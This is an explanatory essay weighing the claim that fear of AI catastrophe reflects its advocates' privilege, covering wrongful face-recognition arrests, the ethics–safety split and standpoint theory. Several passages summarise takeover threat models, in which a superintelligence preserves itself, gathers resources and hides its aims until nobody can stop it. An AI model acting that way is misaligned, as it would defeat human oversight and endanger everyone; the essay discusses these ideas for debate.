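# The charge that worry about AI catastrophe reflects the privilege of the people who voice it

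## What the charge says

Some people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) fear that a future system will escape human control and kill much or all of humanity. Others point to the harm that current systems already do, for instance when police jail an innocent person because software mistook his face for someone else's. Since about 2016, a number of ethics scholars and journalists have argued that the fear of catastrophe owes less to the technology than to the people who voice it. They describe these people as wealthy technologists, most of them white and male, whom the current harm does not affect. Kate Crawford's 2016 New York Times essay *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* is an early example.

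### The feared catastrophe and the harms of today

The gravest possibility is called existential risk. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), defines it as a risk that intelligent life from Earth will die out too early, or will permanently lose most of its potential to develop in desirable ways. This includes a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Catastrophic AI risk is a wider term for the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death or worse, through loss of control or misuse.

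Some people rank existential risk above every other problem because of a calculation. Bostrom supposes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, which leaves room for at least 10^16 future lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then save, in expectation, a hundred million lives. The calculation assumes, as Bostrom acknowledges, that the value of lives adds up and that a life counts the same whenever it takes place and whether or not the person exists yet. Anyone who accepts these assumptions will find nearly every present injustice small by comparison. In *Whose Safety?*, Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro (2026) object to this because under such a calculation a harm that falls on one group, such as Black people, never counts as existential.

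The fear centres on a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Bostrom (2009), in the short essay *Superintelligence*, gave reasons to expect one soon after AI reaches the human level. Electronic hardware runs far faster than neurons, anyone can copy a program along with everything it has learned, and a system that can improve its own design could do so repeatedly, faster each time. He left open whether the result would be good or bad. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, sets out the case that it could be bad. Unless its makers manage to give a superintelligence goals that fit human welfare, it may pursue others, and almost any goal gives it reason to keep itself running, gather resources and conceal its aims until nobody can stop it. Häggström concedes that this argument is not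 a proof, but thinks it strong enough that ignoring it would be foolish.

Present harms are the damage that deployed AI systems already do, such as biased decisions, surveillance, exploited labour and fraud. In a recent Florida case, Jacksonville investigators used face-recognition software on footage of a man who had sold a stolen car, and it returned Jalil Richardson as an 85 per cent match. Richardson lived 400 miles away, and time cards put him at work during the sale. Police still arrested him, and he spent 86 days in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026). He says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children. The sheriff's office denies that the match was decisive, but the only other known investigative step was a photo line-up. That is weak support, because the software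 picks out people who look like the culprit, so a witness will tend to pick the same face.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has counted at least 15 such arrests in the United States since 2019. When the count stood at 14, Yu and Wessler, who work on privacy and technology at the ACLU, noted that most of the people arrested were Black. Tests of the software that British police use to search their national database also found racial disparities. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* reports that, in a limited set of circumstances, the false positive rate was 0.04 per cent for white subjects, 4 per cent for Asian subjects and 5.5 per cent for Black subjects. For Black women it was 9.9 per cent. Harms of this kind have identifiable victims, and courts can deal with them. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition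 Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let a wrongful-arrest suit go ahead on the ground that an uncorroborated match cannot justify an arrest. Nobody can yet identify a victim of superintelligence, and much of the dispute is about how much that difference matters.

### Two research communities

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told an audience in 2022 that until recently he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant nearly the same thing, but had learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström repeats the remark and considers it exaggerated but not baseless.

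AI ethics is the research community mainly concerned with present harms, fairness, accountability and power. According to Silva and Oduro, it grew out of studies of systems in use, such as face-analysis software whose error rates differed by race and gender and a health-care algorithm that referred too few Black patients. Its members tend to trace a system's failures to the society around it, including old inequalities that its data carry forward. So they ask whose interests a system serves, and they recommend regulation, outside audits and a say for the people affected, as well as technical fixes.

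AI safety is the research community concerned mainly with keeping advanced AI under control and preventing catastrophe. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who argues that any superintelligence built with current methods will escape control and drive humanity extinct. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and colleagues turned such worries into engineering tasks, such as supervising a system whose work people cannot easily check. Researchers in this tradition usually look for the fault in the objective the designers gave the machine.

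AI safety research covers more than catastrophe. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes how often writers define the field by catastrophic harm alone, and proposes a broader conception. Silva and Oduro used language models to sort 69,290 conference papers by title and abstract, and classed 2,182 of them as safety research. Only 28 of those dealt with controlling AI systems, deception by them, their dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Nearly three quarters dealt with working out what happens inside a model, attacking it to find weak points, or training it to behave. Silva and Oduro count only the 28 as work on catastrophe, which is too strict, because much of the other work began as a response to the same fear. But people who write safety papers do not necessarily expect extinction, so anyone who wants to count "the worriers" must first decide whom to include.

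By the same count, safety research rose from 0.5 per cent of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, overtaking ethics research, which stayed between 5 and 7 per cent. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship among researchers with at least two relevant papers and found that 83.1 per cent of ties joined people in the same camp, safety or ethics. But their keyword method labelled about half of those researchers as mixed, so the camps are less distinct than that figure makes them look.

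Longtermism and effective altruism also come up constantly because of their links to AI safety. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. The usual argument for it, as in Bostrom's arithmetic, is that future people may vastly outnumber those alive now. Häggström has used longtermist arguments but now prefers to stress that everyone alive today could die. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning. It has funded much AI safety work, and many safety researchers have a background in it.

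### Four claims in one

Critics charge that the people who fear an AI catastrophe are affluent, mostly white and mostly male technologists whose fear comes from their social position, not from the evidence. They argue that the fear therefore deserves less weight and that it takes attention and money from present harms.

The charge contains four claims. The composition claim is that the people who worry are affluent, mostly white, mostly male technologists. The cause claim is that they worry because of their position in society. The discount claim is that other people should therefore give the worry less weight. The priority claim is that the worry itself does damage by drawing attention and money away from people whom AI already harms.

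Each of these claims can be true while the others are false. Suppose volcanologists warn a poor town that the mountain above it will erupt. They may all be rich men from one university and still have read their instruments correctly, in which case the town should listen. Or they may be as mixed a group as the town itself and be frightened because their standing depends on the mountain, while readings that anyone can check support the warning. A mixed group of honest observers may deserve little weight because its instruments are poor, and the doubters would then be right for reasons unrelated to wealth. And a mixed group with a sound warning may still use up money the town needed for its clinic. Similarly, a research field of mostly affluent men could be right about AI.

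Critics use these claims to support one another. They say that the people who worry come from a narrow group, which makes a social explanation plausible, and they give that explanation as the reason to discount the worry. The priority claim doesn't depend on who worries or why, since money spent on a real danger is also money not spent on something else.

### What would test each claim

| Claim | Evidence that would test it | What leaves it open |
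|---|---|---|
| Composition | Surveys of income, race, gender and country among people who work on catastrophic AI risk, with AI researchers in general for comparison; polls of the public | The biographies of a few famous voices |
| Cause | Accounts of how people came to the worry; comparisons between people of similar background who disagree | A head count, however lopsided |
| Discount | Evidence about the danger itself; arguments about when the origin of a belief lowers its credibility | Findings about who worries, or why, without such an argument |
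| Priority | Funding, press coverage, laws and research on present harms, before and after interest in catastrophe rose; experiments on readers | The growth of AI safety taken alone |

The answer on composition depends on which group is meant, though composition looks like the easiest of the four to check. Crawford wrote of the "loudest voices" in a passage that the blog Boing Boing quotes. They may differ from the few thousand people who do the research, and both groups may differ from the members of the public who tell pollsters they are afraid.

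To test whether privilege causes the worry, comparing people who worry with people who don't matters more than counting how many worriers are privileged. Häggström describes a third camp, the accelerationists, who think excessive caution is the greater threat to human flourishing. He names the investor Marc Andreessen and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who are also prosperous men in technology but dismiss the danger. Wealth and sex alone therefore cannot explain who worries, and anyone who defends the causal claim has to name some narrower feature of the worriers' lives. Häggström also offers this type of explanation for people who dismiss the danger. He suggests that some AI ethicists dismiss extinction because they see every issue as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups, and a disaster that kills everyone does not fit that view. He calls this the most speculative part of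 his essay, and it needs the same kind of support as the claim about the technologists.

No survey can settle whether the worry should be discounted because of who voices it. Defenders of that claim can appeal to standpoint epistemology, the view that social position affects what people can easily know and that marginalised positions can give an advantage. They can also offer a debunking argument, which aims to show that a belief is unjustified because its cause has nothing to do with whether it is true. Either way, one still has to weigh the evidence on the danger itself.

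The priority claim is causal, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks it into steps. The argument is that talk of existential risk has certain effects, including more hype and investment in AI; if it has those effects, it distracts from present harms; therefore, it distracts from them. The paper then examines whether each effect occurs, and whether the talk caused it or something else did, such as ordinary competition for profit. Häggström adds that the total amount of attention need not be fixed. Interest in catastrophe could increase overall interest in how AI affects society, and AI ethics could benefit.

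### Where people stand

Crawford, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres are among the best-known people who make the charge in some form, and Silva and Oduro have renewed it in a radical version. They argue that anti-Blackness is itself a catastrophe, so the line between "catastrophe" and "bias" depends on whose suffering is at stake, not on how severe it is. As evidence, they report that 8 of the 2,182 safety abstracts mention race and none names a Black community. This shows what the papers are about, but not who wrote them or why. Silva and Oduro also acknowledge that the definitions behind the count mostly assigned studies of social bias to ethics rather than safety from the start.

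Häggström rejects the charge. He thinks what matters is whether the danger is real, and he complains that the critics rarely answer the arguments for it. He does grant them the sociological point that the heads of three leading AI companies signed a public warning about extinction and then kept racing to build the technology.

Others accept part of the charge, most often that the field is narrow or that present harms get too little attention, but deny that this makes the danger unreal. Roytburg and Miller take a similar position. They leave the complaint about distraction open, and they argue that a system must be just to be safe and controllable to be just.

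## The argument that the worriers are insulated from present harms

Crawford put the charge in its best-known form in June 2016, when she was a researcher at Microsoft. Her New York Times essay opens with warnings from Bostrom and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, about the "singularity", the point at which machines become smarter than humans. She notes that these warnings have brought in millions of dollars and led to many conferences. She calls them hand-wringing that distracts from problems AI may already be making worse at work, at home and in the courts.

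### Crawford's inference

She is referring to sexism, racism and other discrimination that developers build into software. Boing Boing's summary of the essay lists sentencing, policing, hiring, terrorist watch lists and online harassment, and adds that the mathematics behind such systems makes their decisions look objective. Software that forecasts crime from past arrests, for example, can send officers back to the districts where they already made the most arrests, and the new arrests then seem to confirm the forecast.

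Crawford then writes that "the loudest voices debating the potential dangers of superintelligence are affluent white men", and that perhaps "for them, the biggest threat" is a machine that would become their "apex predator". For people who already suffer bias or exclusion, she writes, "the threats are here". By choosing the image of an apex predator, an animal that nothing else hunts, she hints that men at the top of their society have little to fear except something that could take their place. She was blunter in a tweet announcing the essay, which the University of Pennsylvania account pennmkse passed on. There she dropped the "perhaps", wrote of billionaires rather than affluent men, and promised to explain "why billionaires fear the rise of an AI apex predator".

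Even if Crawford is right about these men, their fear may still be justified. Suppose two people each face a 1 in 100 chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. One is poor and also faces a 1 in 5 chance that she will lose her job, home or liberty because of a faulty program. The other is rich, and his chance of such a loss is 1 in 1,000. He will call catastrophe the bigger threat and she may well name the program, although they agree on how likely a catastrophe is. Their circumstances explain why they rank the threats differently, but don't show that either has the odds wrong. To call the rich man's fear a distraction, Crawford also needs the priority claim.

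She also thinks it matters who is speaking, whatever their motives. Digital Trends' *Will AI built by a 'sea of dudes' understand women?* reports her conclusion that AI will reflect the values of its creators. If so, a narrow group of creators is a problem even when they all mean well.

### The press reports of 2015 and 2016

A year before Crawford's essay, the journalist Dylan Matthews attended Effective Altruism Global, a conference on Google's campus in California, and described it for Vox in *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). Matthews admired much about effective altruism and credited it with saving lives, but he found the movement "very white, very male, and dominated by tech industry workers", and thought its ideas increasingly reflected its members' class position and interests. It had begun by fighting global poverty and was now putting more and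 more money into computer science research to prevent an AI apocalypse. Several people told him that poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015), he called a panel on AI risk the conference's "most hyped event". Its speakers were Musk, Bostrom, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, all white men, so Crawford's description of the loudest voices was accurate.

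Crawford suggests that these men fear superintelligence because little else threatens them, whereas Matthews suggests that computer science graduates have persuaded one another that the best way to save the world is to do computer science research. Crawford's explanation implies that wealth should matter more than training, but if Matthews is right, a computer scientist from a poor family should be as prone to the fear as one from a rich family, and more prone to it than a rich lawyer.

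Matthews had another objection, which the blog post *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021) quotes. Some attendees used Bostrom's kind of arithmetic, with 10^52 possible future people, to argue that even a tiny chance of reducing AI risk outweighed any work on poverty. Matthews answered that this logic could defend just about anything. His objection is to the arithmetic, so it applies whatever the class of the person using it.

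Michelle Hutchinson and a colleague at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement, replied in *Effective altruism is a big tent*. They agreed that calling poverty a rounding error was indefensible and that the movement could do better on diversity. But they said that people focused on AI were a minority of the movement and that many members still considered global poverty the most pressing problem. This split, like the existence of rich technologists who dismiss the danger, is evidence against explaining the worry by race, sex and wealth alone, since Matthews described the whole movement as very white and very male. His suggestion about computer scientists holds up better because it concerns a narrower group.

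In June 2016 Jack Clark, a Bloomberg reporter who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, wrote that women made up 13.7 per cent of those who attended NIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, in 2015. GenderAvenger's *Artificial Intelligence Has a Sea of Dudes' Problem* reprints his finding. The phrase "sea of dudes" came from the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell, whom Digital Trends' *AI world populated by a 'sea of dudes,' Gates says* quotes. The imbalance lasted, according to figures that Fortune (2019) reported from AI Now, a research group at New York University that Crawford helped to found. Men held 80 per cent of professorships in AI, and women made up 15 per cent of the AI research staff at Facebook and 10 per cent at Google.

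These counts did not record people's views on superintelligence, and the field included people who feared it, people who thought the fear silly and people who had never considered it. The figures therefore show only that the worriers came from a field of mostly men. They bear more directly on present harms, since a team whose members are nearly all alike can easily fail to notice whom its data leave out. *The Challenge of Diversity in the AI World* (Scherer, 2016) gives the example of speech recognition that learns only from proper British English and then fails to understand slang from an American inner city.

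Scherer's post, which cites both Clark and Crawford, appeared on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to steer technology away from extreme large-scale risks. Scherer suspected that the field's lack of diversity had distorted its idea of intelligence, though he allowed that he might be wrong. He also pointed to an earlier post on the site about why humanity needs more women's participation to make the most of its collective intelligence. Its author, Émile Torres, later became one of the institute's fiercest critics. So in 2016 people who worried about catastrophe were already publishing complaints about the lack of diversity in AI.

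In October that year Crawford returned to the subject in *Nature* with the law professor Ryan Calo. Crawford and Calo (2016) complained that hypothetical situations had come to dominate public debate about AI. The most discussed was a machine that ends up ruling or destroying humanity. Another was the trolley problem, in which a driverless car must choose whom to kill. They argued that the trolley problem gives little help in deciding whether to spend money on public transport instead of driverless cars. Meanwhile, hospitals and courts were using AI systems without an agreed way to measure their lasting effects on people.

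Much of their evidence concerns disadvantaged groups. One study found that Google searches for first names common among Black people were 25 per cent more likely to bring up adverts for criminal-records checks. ProPublica found that software judges use to estimate the risk of reoffending wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk at almost twice the rate it did white defendants. In Chicago, police used software to list the people most likely to be involved in a shooting, which made officers more likely to target them but did not reduce crime. But the evidence also includes a danger that rich patients would have shared. A program told doctors to send pneumonia patients with asthma home. Hospitals had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records of patients who later needed more treatment, and the program classed them as low-risk.

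Crawford and Calo say nothing about the race or wealth of people who fear superintelligence. They argue that researchers neglect the effects of systems already in use, partly because of fears about the future. Someone could accept this argument and still believe that worriers come from every part of society. Crawford and Calo make a stronger case for the neglect than for its cause. The public debate's focus on hypothetical machines is not evidence that researchers would otherwise have studied courts and hospitals.

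Crawford's later criticism focused more on power than on fear. *How AI Fails Us* (2021), which she wrote with Siddarth, Acemoglu and others, objects to the goal of building autonomous machines that surpass people, because the attempt concentrates money and decisions in "an engineering elite". The paper estimates that Microsoft invested $1 billion in a single year in the language model GPT-3 through its maker, OpenAI, which then had about 150 staff. It compares this with the Soviet planning agency, which directed roughly as much investment per employee in 1975. It calls for "an ecology rather than an eschatology" (a doctrine about the end of the world). Many people who fear superintelligence could agree with this, since they also object to a few companies racing to build it.

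Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* combines the two complaints by saying that the loudest prophets of superintelligence are the people building it. That is true of Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, but not of Bostrom, a philosopher who has never run an AI company.

### Standpoint epistemology

"Rich men worry about rich men's problems" is only a jibe unless something connects a man's position in society with what he is able to know. Standpoint epistemology is a theory of that connection. Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, traces it to the philosopher Hegel, who thought that the relation between master and slave was easier to understand from the slave's side, and to Marx, who made a similar claim for factory workers. Feminist philosophers extended it to women in the 1970s. Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, gives a careful modern version. With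 premises about AI added, the argument runs:

1. People's place in society shapes and limits what they know.
2. People whom society oppresses can therefore know some things that privileged people don't, or know them better.
3. This advantage is not automatic. People achieve a standpoint by working out critically how power affects what they and others believe.
4. The advantage covers some subjects and not others.
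5. Present harms from AI fall most heavily on people who are already disadvantaged, and few of them help to decide which AI dangers get studied.
6. So the usual list of AI dangers probably omits or underrates some that these people are well placed to notice, and researchers should take their questions from those people's lives.

Harding explains why ordinary scientific care does not remove the problem. When different teams repeat an experiment, differences in their results can reveal a bias that only one team has, but not a bias they all share. A community made up largely of similar people has more shared assumptions and fewer members likely to question them. This problem is especially serious for superintelligence, because nobody in 2016 could run an experiment on one, so forecasts rested heavily on assumptions about, for instance, how much power intelligence brings.

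Wylie's main example for the claim that oppressed people can know more comes from a novel, Barbara Neely's *Blanche on the Lam*, in which a Black domestic worker solves a murder in the rich white family that employs her. The family ignores her, so she hears their conversations and sees their rubbish. She learns their history from other domestic workers, and she can read her employers' motives because her living depends on it. Wylie calls such a person an insider-outsider, someone who has to understand the world of the privileged in detail while belonging to a community that sees it differently. Timnit Gebru fits the description well. She was an AI researcher at Google in 2019, when AI Now published its figures, and the study quotes her recollection that she was one of six Black people among 8,500 attendees at a leading AI conference in 2016.

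Critics of AI research predict that changing who works in a field changes the questions it studies, and archaeology provides evidence for this, though it is only one field. Research on gender in the past expanded rapidly in the 1990s, after the first cohorts in which more than a fifth of archaeologists were women had entered the field. Women did most of this work, and it led the whole discipline to take up questions that male colleagues had neglected. Nearly half of those who attended the first conference on the subject, in 1989, disavowed any affiliation with feminism, so many of the newcomers noticed the gap without first adopting a feminist standpoint.

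Standpoint theory holds that a standpoint must be achieved. Wylie reports that its defenders and critics agree that any workable version must reject the idea, common in caricatures of the theory, that oppressed people automatically know better. People outside an oppressed group can also achieve its standpoint. Harding points out that Hegel was not a slave and Marx was not a factory worker, and Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, concludes that men can achieve a feminist standpoint and white people a Black feminist one. An affluent white technologist could therefore learn to see what AI does to poor defendants, and a critic who says he has failed to do so has to show it from his work rather than his wealth.

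The advantage also has limits. Workers in the factories along Mexico's northern border know exactly how managers get more work out of them. But they may not know why the company moved the factory there from West Virginia, because their poverty keeps them from getting the information about international finance that would explain it. Wylie concludes that the advantage is "neither automatic nor all encompassing". By the same reasoning, a man arrested because of a false face match knows things about policing that the software's designers do not, but he cannot learn from the experience whether a superintelligence would resist being switched off.

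So the theory supports a narrower conclusion than critics often draw. Harding says that marginalised lives provide the problems and the research agendas, "not the solutions". That is a good reason to add neglected dangers to the list, and perhaps to move them up it, but not to remove superintelligence. Wylie allows that one can judge a group's claims less reliable because of the conditions in which it produced them, but she asks for an empirical study of how those conditions affect that particular kind of knowledge. Crawford's remark about affluent white men is a hypothesis that such a study could test.

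### Worlds that have already ended

In *Worlding beyond 'the' 'end' of 'the world'* (2020), Audra Mitchell and Aadita Chaudhury apply a similar argument to the idea of catastrophe itself. They argue that Western visions of the world's end treat the collapse of white, Western societies as the end of everyone's world, and overlook Indigenous, Black and other peoples whose worlds conquest and enslavement have already destroyed. On this view, the descendants of survivors know more about the end of the world than the people who write forecasts. Silva and Oduro make a related argument that anti-Blackness is already a catastrophe.

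Disease, war and forced labour killed most of the Indigenous population of the Americas within about a century and a half of Columbus's arrival. This was not an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, because humanity as a whole survived. A reader whose ancestors died in it may fairly ask whose potential the definition protects. Mitchell and Chaudhury are right that a people can lose everything that made up its world while an outside observer sees only a setback.

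But it's less clear that this history counts against the fear of superintelligence. The peoples of the Americas met strangers with more powerful technology whose aims had little to do with their welfare. Many could not tell at first how dangerous the strangers were, and by the time they could, it was often too late to resist. People who fear superintelligence expect something much like this to happen to all of humanity. Someone who learns from colonial history that the strong seldom spare the weak has a reason to share the fear. Human extinction would also leave no descendants to rebuild and describe what happened, as the descendants of colonised peoples have done.

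### Who suffers most in a disaster

The charge also relies on an ambiguity about who is in danger. If it means that catastrophe mainly threatens the rich, as the phrase "for them, the biggest threat" may suggest, it is probably false, because money protects people in disasters. In January 2010 a magnitude 7.0 earthquake killed tens of thousands of people in Haiti, and by some estimates more than 200,000. The following month a far stronger earthquake, of magnitude 8.8, killed about 500 in Chile, a much richer country. Some of the difference is because the Haitian earthquake struck close to a crowded capital, but Chile also had stricter building rules and the means to enforce them.

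An AI catastrophe that stopped short of extinction would very likely hurt poor people most. If someone used AI to design a virus, or an attack shut down the systems that deliver food and power, poor people would have the fewest doctors and the smallest reserves. Crawford and Calo find that today's AI systems disproportionately harm people who are already disadvantaged. If everyone died, wealth would make no difference. So people who are safe from present harms are not especially exposed to future ones, and the catastrophe an affluent person fears would hurt others at least as badly.

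This doesn't refute Crawford's point about attention. Extinction may preoccupy the rich because it is one of the few dangers they can't buy their way out of, even though the poor would die in it too. A defender of the charge can add that if the poor would bear the worst of a catastrophe short of extinction, researchers ought to ask who would get the vaccine and whose electricity would come back first, and that a research community of comfortable people may neglect to do so. That criticism is about how they study the danger, and it assumes that the danger deserves study.

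### Who speaks for the marginalised

Even if everyone agrees that marginalised people should have more say about AI, somebody has to speak for them. The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò thinks the usual way of choosing that person is flawed. In what he calls deference, people in a meeting hand authority to whoever present belongs to a marginalised group. Táíwò accepts that social position shapes knowledge, but he objects that money, schooling and luck have already decided who gets into the meeting, so the people worst off are not there. Listeners who defer to a Black professor may feel they have done their duty to Black prisoners whom nobody has consulted.

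He would rather people build institutions that get results for those outside the room. One of his examples is Flint, Michigan, where officials insisted the water was safe. Residents knew something was wrong and worked with scientists, who tested the water and found lead. This is close to Harding's division of labour, in which the people affected raise the problem and the answer may come from elsewhere.

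Táíwò's objection counts against some uses of the charge. Crawford was a Microsoft researcher writing about marginalised people in one of the world's most influential newspapers. If a comfortable position disqualified the affluent men she criticised from judging which dangers matter, it is hard to see why it did not disqualify her too. Harding holds that anyone can start from the lives of the oppressed if they do the work, which would let Crawford speak. But it would let the affluent men speak too, and the question would then be which of them have done the work.

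The objection applies equally to people who warn of catastrophe when they claim to speak for all humanity or for future generations. Crawford's contrast also includes the factual claim that existing threats matter more than superintelligence to people who face bias. Neither a scholar who studies those people nor a technologist can establish that without asking them.

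## The claim that people who prize intelligence overrate its power

Crawford's version of the charge is about wealth. Another version holds that programmers, scientists and philosophers owe their pay and standing to their intelligence, so they come to believe that enough intelligence can achieve almost anything. They then fear a machine more intelligent than they are. The writer Venkatesh Rao, in *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism*, blames "clever people overestimating the importance of cleverness".

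This argument combines a psychological claim with a factual one. The psychological claim is that people who fear AI catastrophe believe in the power of intelligence because their own status depends on being intelligent. The factual claim is that experiments, resources and institutions limit what intelligence can do, so even a brilliant machine could not do what they fear. Either claim can be true without the other. For instance, if intelligence can do little without laboratories and factories, the fear is exaggerated even if the people who hold it take no pride in their own intelligence.

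The critics usually target the "intelligence explosion", the accelerating self-improvement that Bostrom described. As the philosopher David Thorstad explains the idea, this process would quickly make AI systems orders of magnitude more intelligent than the people who built them.

### Cegłowski's two lines of attack

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski made both claims in *The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016), a talk he gave at a web conference in Zagreb four months after Crawford's essay. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended the talk almost ten years later.

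Cegłowski thinks there are two ways to judge a strange argument, and he applies both to the fear of superintelligence. If visitors in robes come to your door and announce that a UFO is on its way, you can examine their reasons, or you can notice the robes and the remote compound where they live and conclude that they belong to a cult, however good their reasons sound.

Cegłowski makes most of his objections to the reasons through jokes. Stephen Hawking was brilliant but could not have talked a cat into a carrier, and an AI on a server would also have to get its way by talking. In the 1930s Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to get rid of the emus plaguing farmers. The cleverest person Cegłowski ever met was a room-mate who lay around playing World of Warcraft, so intelligence need not bring ambition. On the sitcom *Gilligan's Island*, a brilliant professor can't get a handful of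 castaways to build a boat. Cegłowski concludes that intelligence belongs more to a whole civilisation than to single minds. He says that Intel's best chip designers, stranded on a desert island, would take centuries to make another chip.

The animal examples support his argument less than he suggests. Hawking could have asked someone else to pick up the cat, and humans collectively decide where cats live and whether they breed. The emus outlasted the soldiers, but the government later paid bounties for killing them, and farmers claimed more than 57,000 bounties in six months of 1934. The desert island example is a more serious argument, and Chollet emphasized it a year later.

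Cegłowski offers several explanations for why people believe in AI risk. One is that the fear is a religion for atheists, who build their god instead of worshipping one, complete with immortality, a sense of urgency and appeals for money. Another is that very clever people can talk themselves into anything. He calls AI risk "string theory for computer programmers" because it is fun to think about and no experiment can test it. He also compares the believers to nine-year-olds who mistake their own torchlit shadows on the tent wall for a monster. Bostrom lists six skills that an AI would need to take over the world, including hacking, strategy and social manipulation. Cegłowski thinks Silicon Valley's believers, such as Altman, are working through the same list themselves.

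If long chains of reasoning are to blame, mathematicians and philosophers should be most at risk, but if people are frightened by distorted images of themselves, ambitious entrepreneurs should be. Cegłowski's only evidence for choosing between these explanations is his impressions of the industry he works in.

Cegłowski's own opening story also counts against judging a fear by the people who hold it. Before the first atomic test, physicists asked whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They settled the question by calculation, without considering what sort of person would worry about it. Cegłowski says they could trust the answer because they understood nuclear reactions well. He then compares today's understanding of the mind to alchemy. If that is right, nobody can yet do the equivalent calculation for AI, which is a reason to doubt both confident predictions of doom and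 the claim that they are silly.

### Why clever people might fear a clever machine

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, turned the idea of the shadow into an argument about capitalism. He begins with Musk's example of an AI that has the job of picking strawberries and improves itself until it destroys civilisation to make room for more strawberry fields (the passage is reprinted in New Savanna's *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses*, 2022). Chiang thinks this describes a technology company, which also pursues growth and flattens whatever is in the way. Men like Musk and Bill Gates expect a superintelligence to stop at nothing, he writes, "because that's the attitude they adopted". He thinks such men lack insight, the ability to notice that they have gone too far.

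The psychiatrist Scott Alexander answered Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018). Alexander is reluctant to diagnose projection even in his own patients unless he knows them very well. He describes amateurs who hear a woman say her husband hates their children, tell her she must secretly hate them herself, and are then shocked to learn that the husband is abusing them. Resemblances between a theory and the people who hold it are also easy to find. By Chiang's method, Alexander says, one could explain black holes away as the invention of star physicists who suck up their universities' money.

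Alexander agrees that companies and superintelligences are alike, since both may pursue a goal while ignoring everything else that people value. But he doesn't think this is a reason to expect superintelligence to be harmless. Some of his readers defended Chiang by saying he was really writing about capitalism. That is a fair reading, but if companies are as heedless as Chiang says, the danger looks worse, because companies are building AI.

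Alexander also points out that the theory didn't come from Silicon Valley. Bostrom was at Oxford, and Hawking and the philosopher David Chalmers took the danger seriously before the tycoons did. This weakens an explanation based on capitalism but not one based on cleverness, since a philosopher's standing depends on his intelligence even more than a tycoon's does.

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker writes in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* that stories of AI disaster "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He told Big Think that intelligence is the ability to solve problems and achieve goals, and that it is a mistake to confuse it with megalomania. In his view, natural selection gave humans both intelligence and a taste for dominance, but engineers who build an intelligent machine don't need to give it one.

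Most people who write about the danger already agree that intelligence and goals are separate. They rely on the argument Häggström sets out about what almost any goal would lead a machine to do, which AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence. Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* complain that Pinker never deals with it. According to *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky expects a "smarter and uncaring entity" that kills people without hating them, not marching robots with glowing red eyes. So Pinker may be right about films, and perhaps about some tycoons, but his explanation doesn't fit the fear as its main theorists describe it.

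Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers make a similar complaint about dominance in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They reject the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones, and suspect that it comes partly from "patriarchal assumptions". One of their examples is the Late Devonian period, when spreading plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to kill three quarters of all species, many of them likely more intelligent than plants. The example shows that superior intelligence doesn't decide extinctions, and also that something can cause an extinction without hostility or any goal at all.

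Pinker has a better argument, quoted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* He says a machine that turned people into paperclips because its makers had asked for paperclips would be "artificially stupid", and that no advanced society would build one and put it in charge. Alexander's comparison with companies suggests that a machine could understand what its makers meant and still pursue something else. Facebook's staff know that people enjoy seeing their friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on this. Pinker's argument therefore depends on engineers detecting such a machine and companies refusing to release it, which is a claim about how well institutions work and has little to do with the psychology of alpha males.

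Stephen Cave of Cambridge makes a historical argument, first in a 2017 essay for *Aeon* and more fully in *The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020). Aristotle held that people with more reason should rule and that people who lacked it were slaves by nature. For most of the next two thousand years, Europeans justified power by God or by birth. Aristotle's argument came back in the seventeenth century, when it helped colonisers claim that the peoples they conquered were unfit to govern themselves. Psychologists later tried to prove such rankings with numbers. The United States Army gave intelligence tests to 1.75 million men during the First World War, and the Princeton psychologist Carl Brigham used the results to rank races in 1923. Brigham later admitted that his analysis was baseless.

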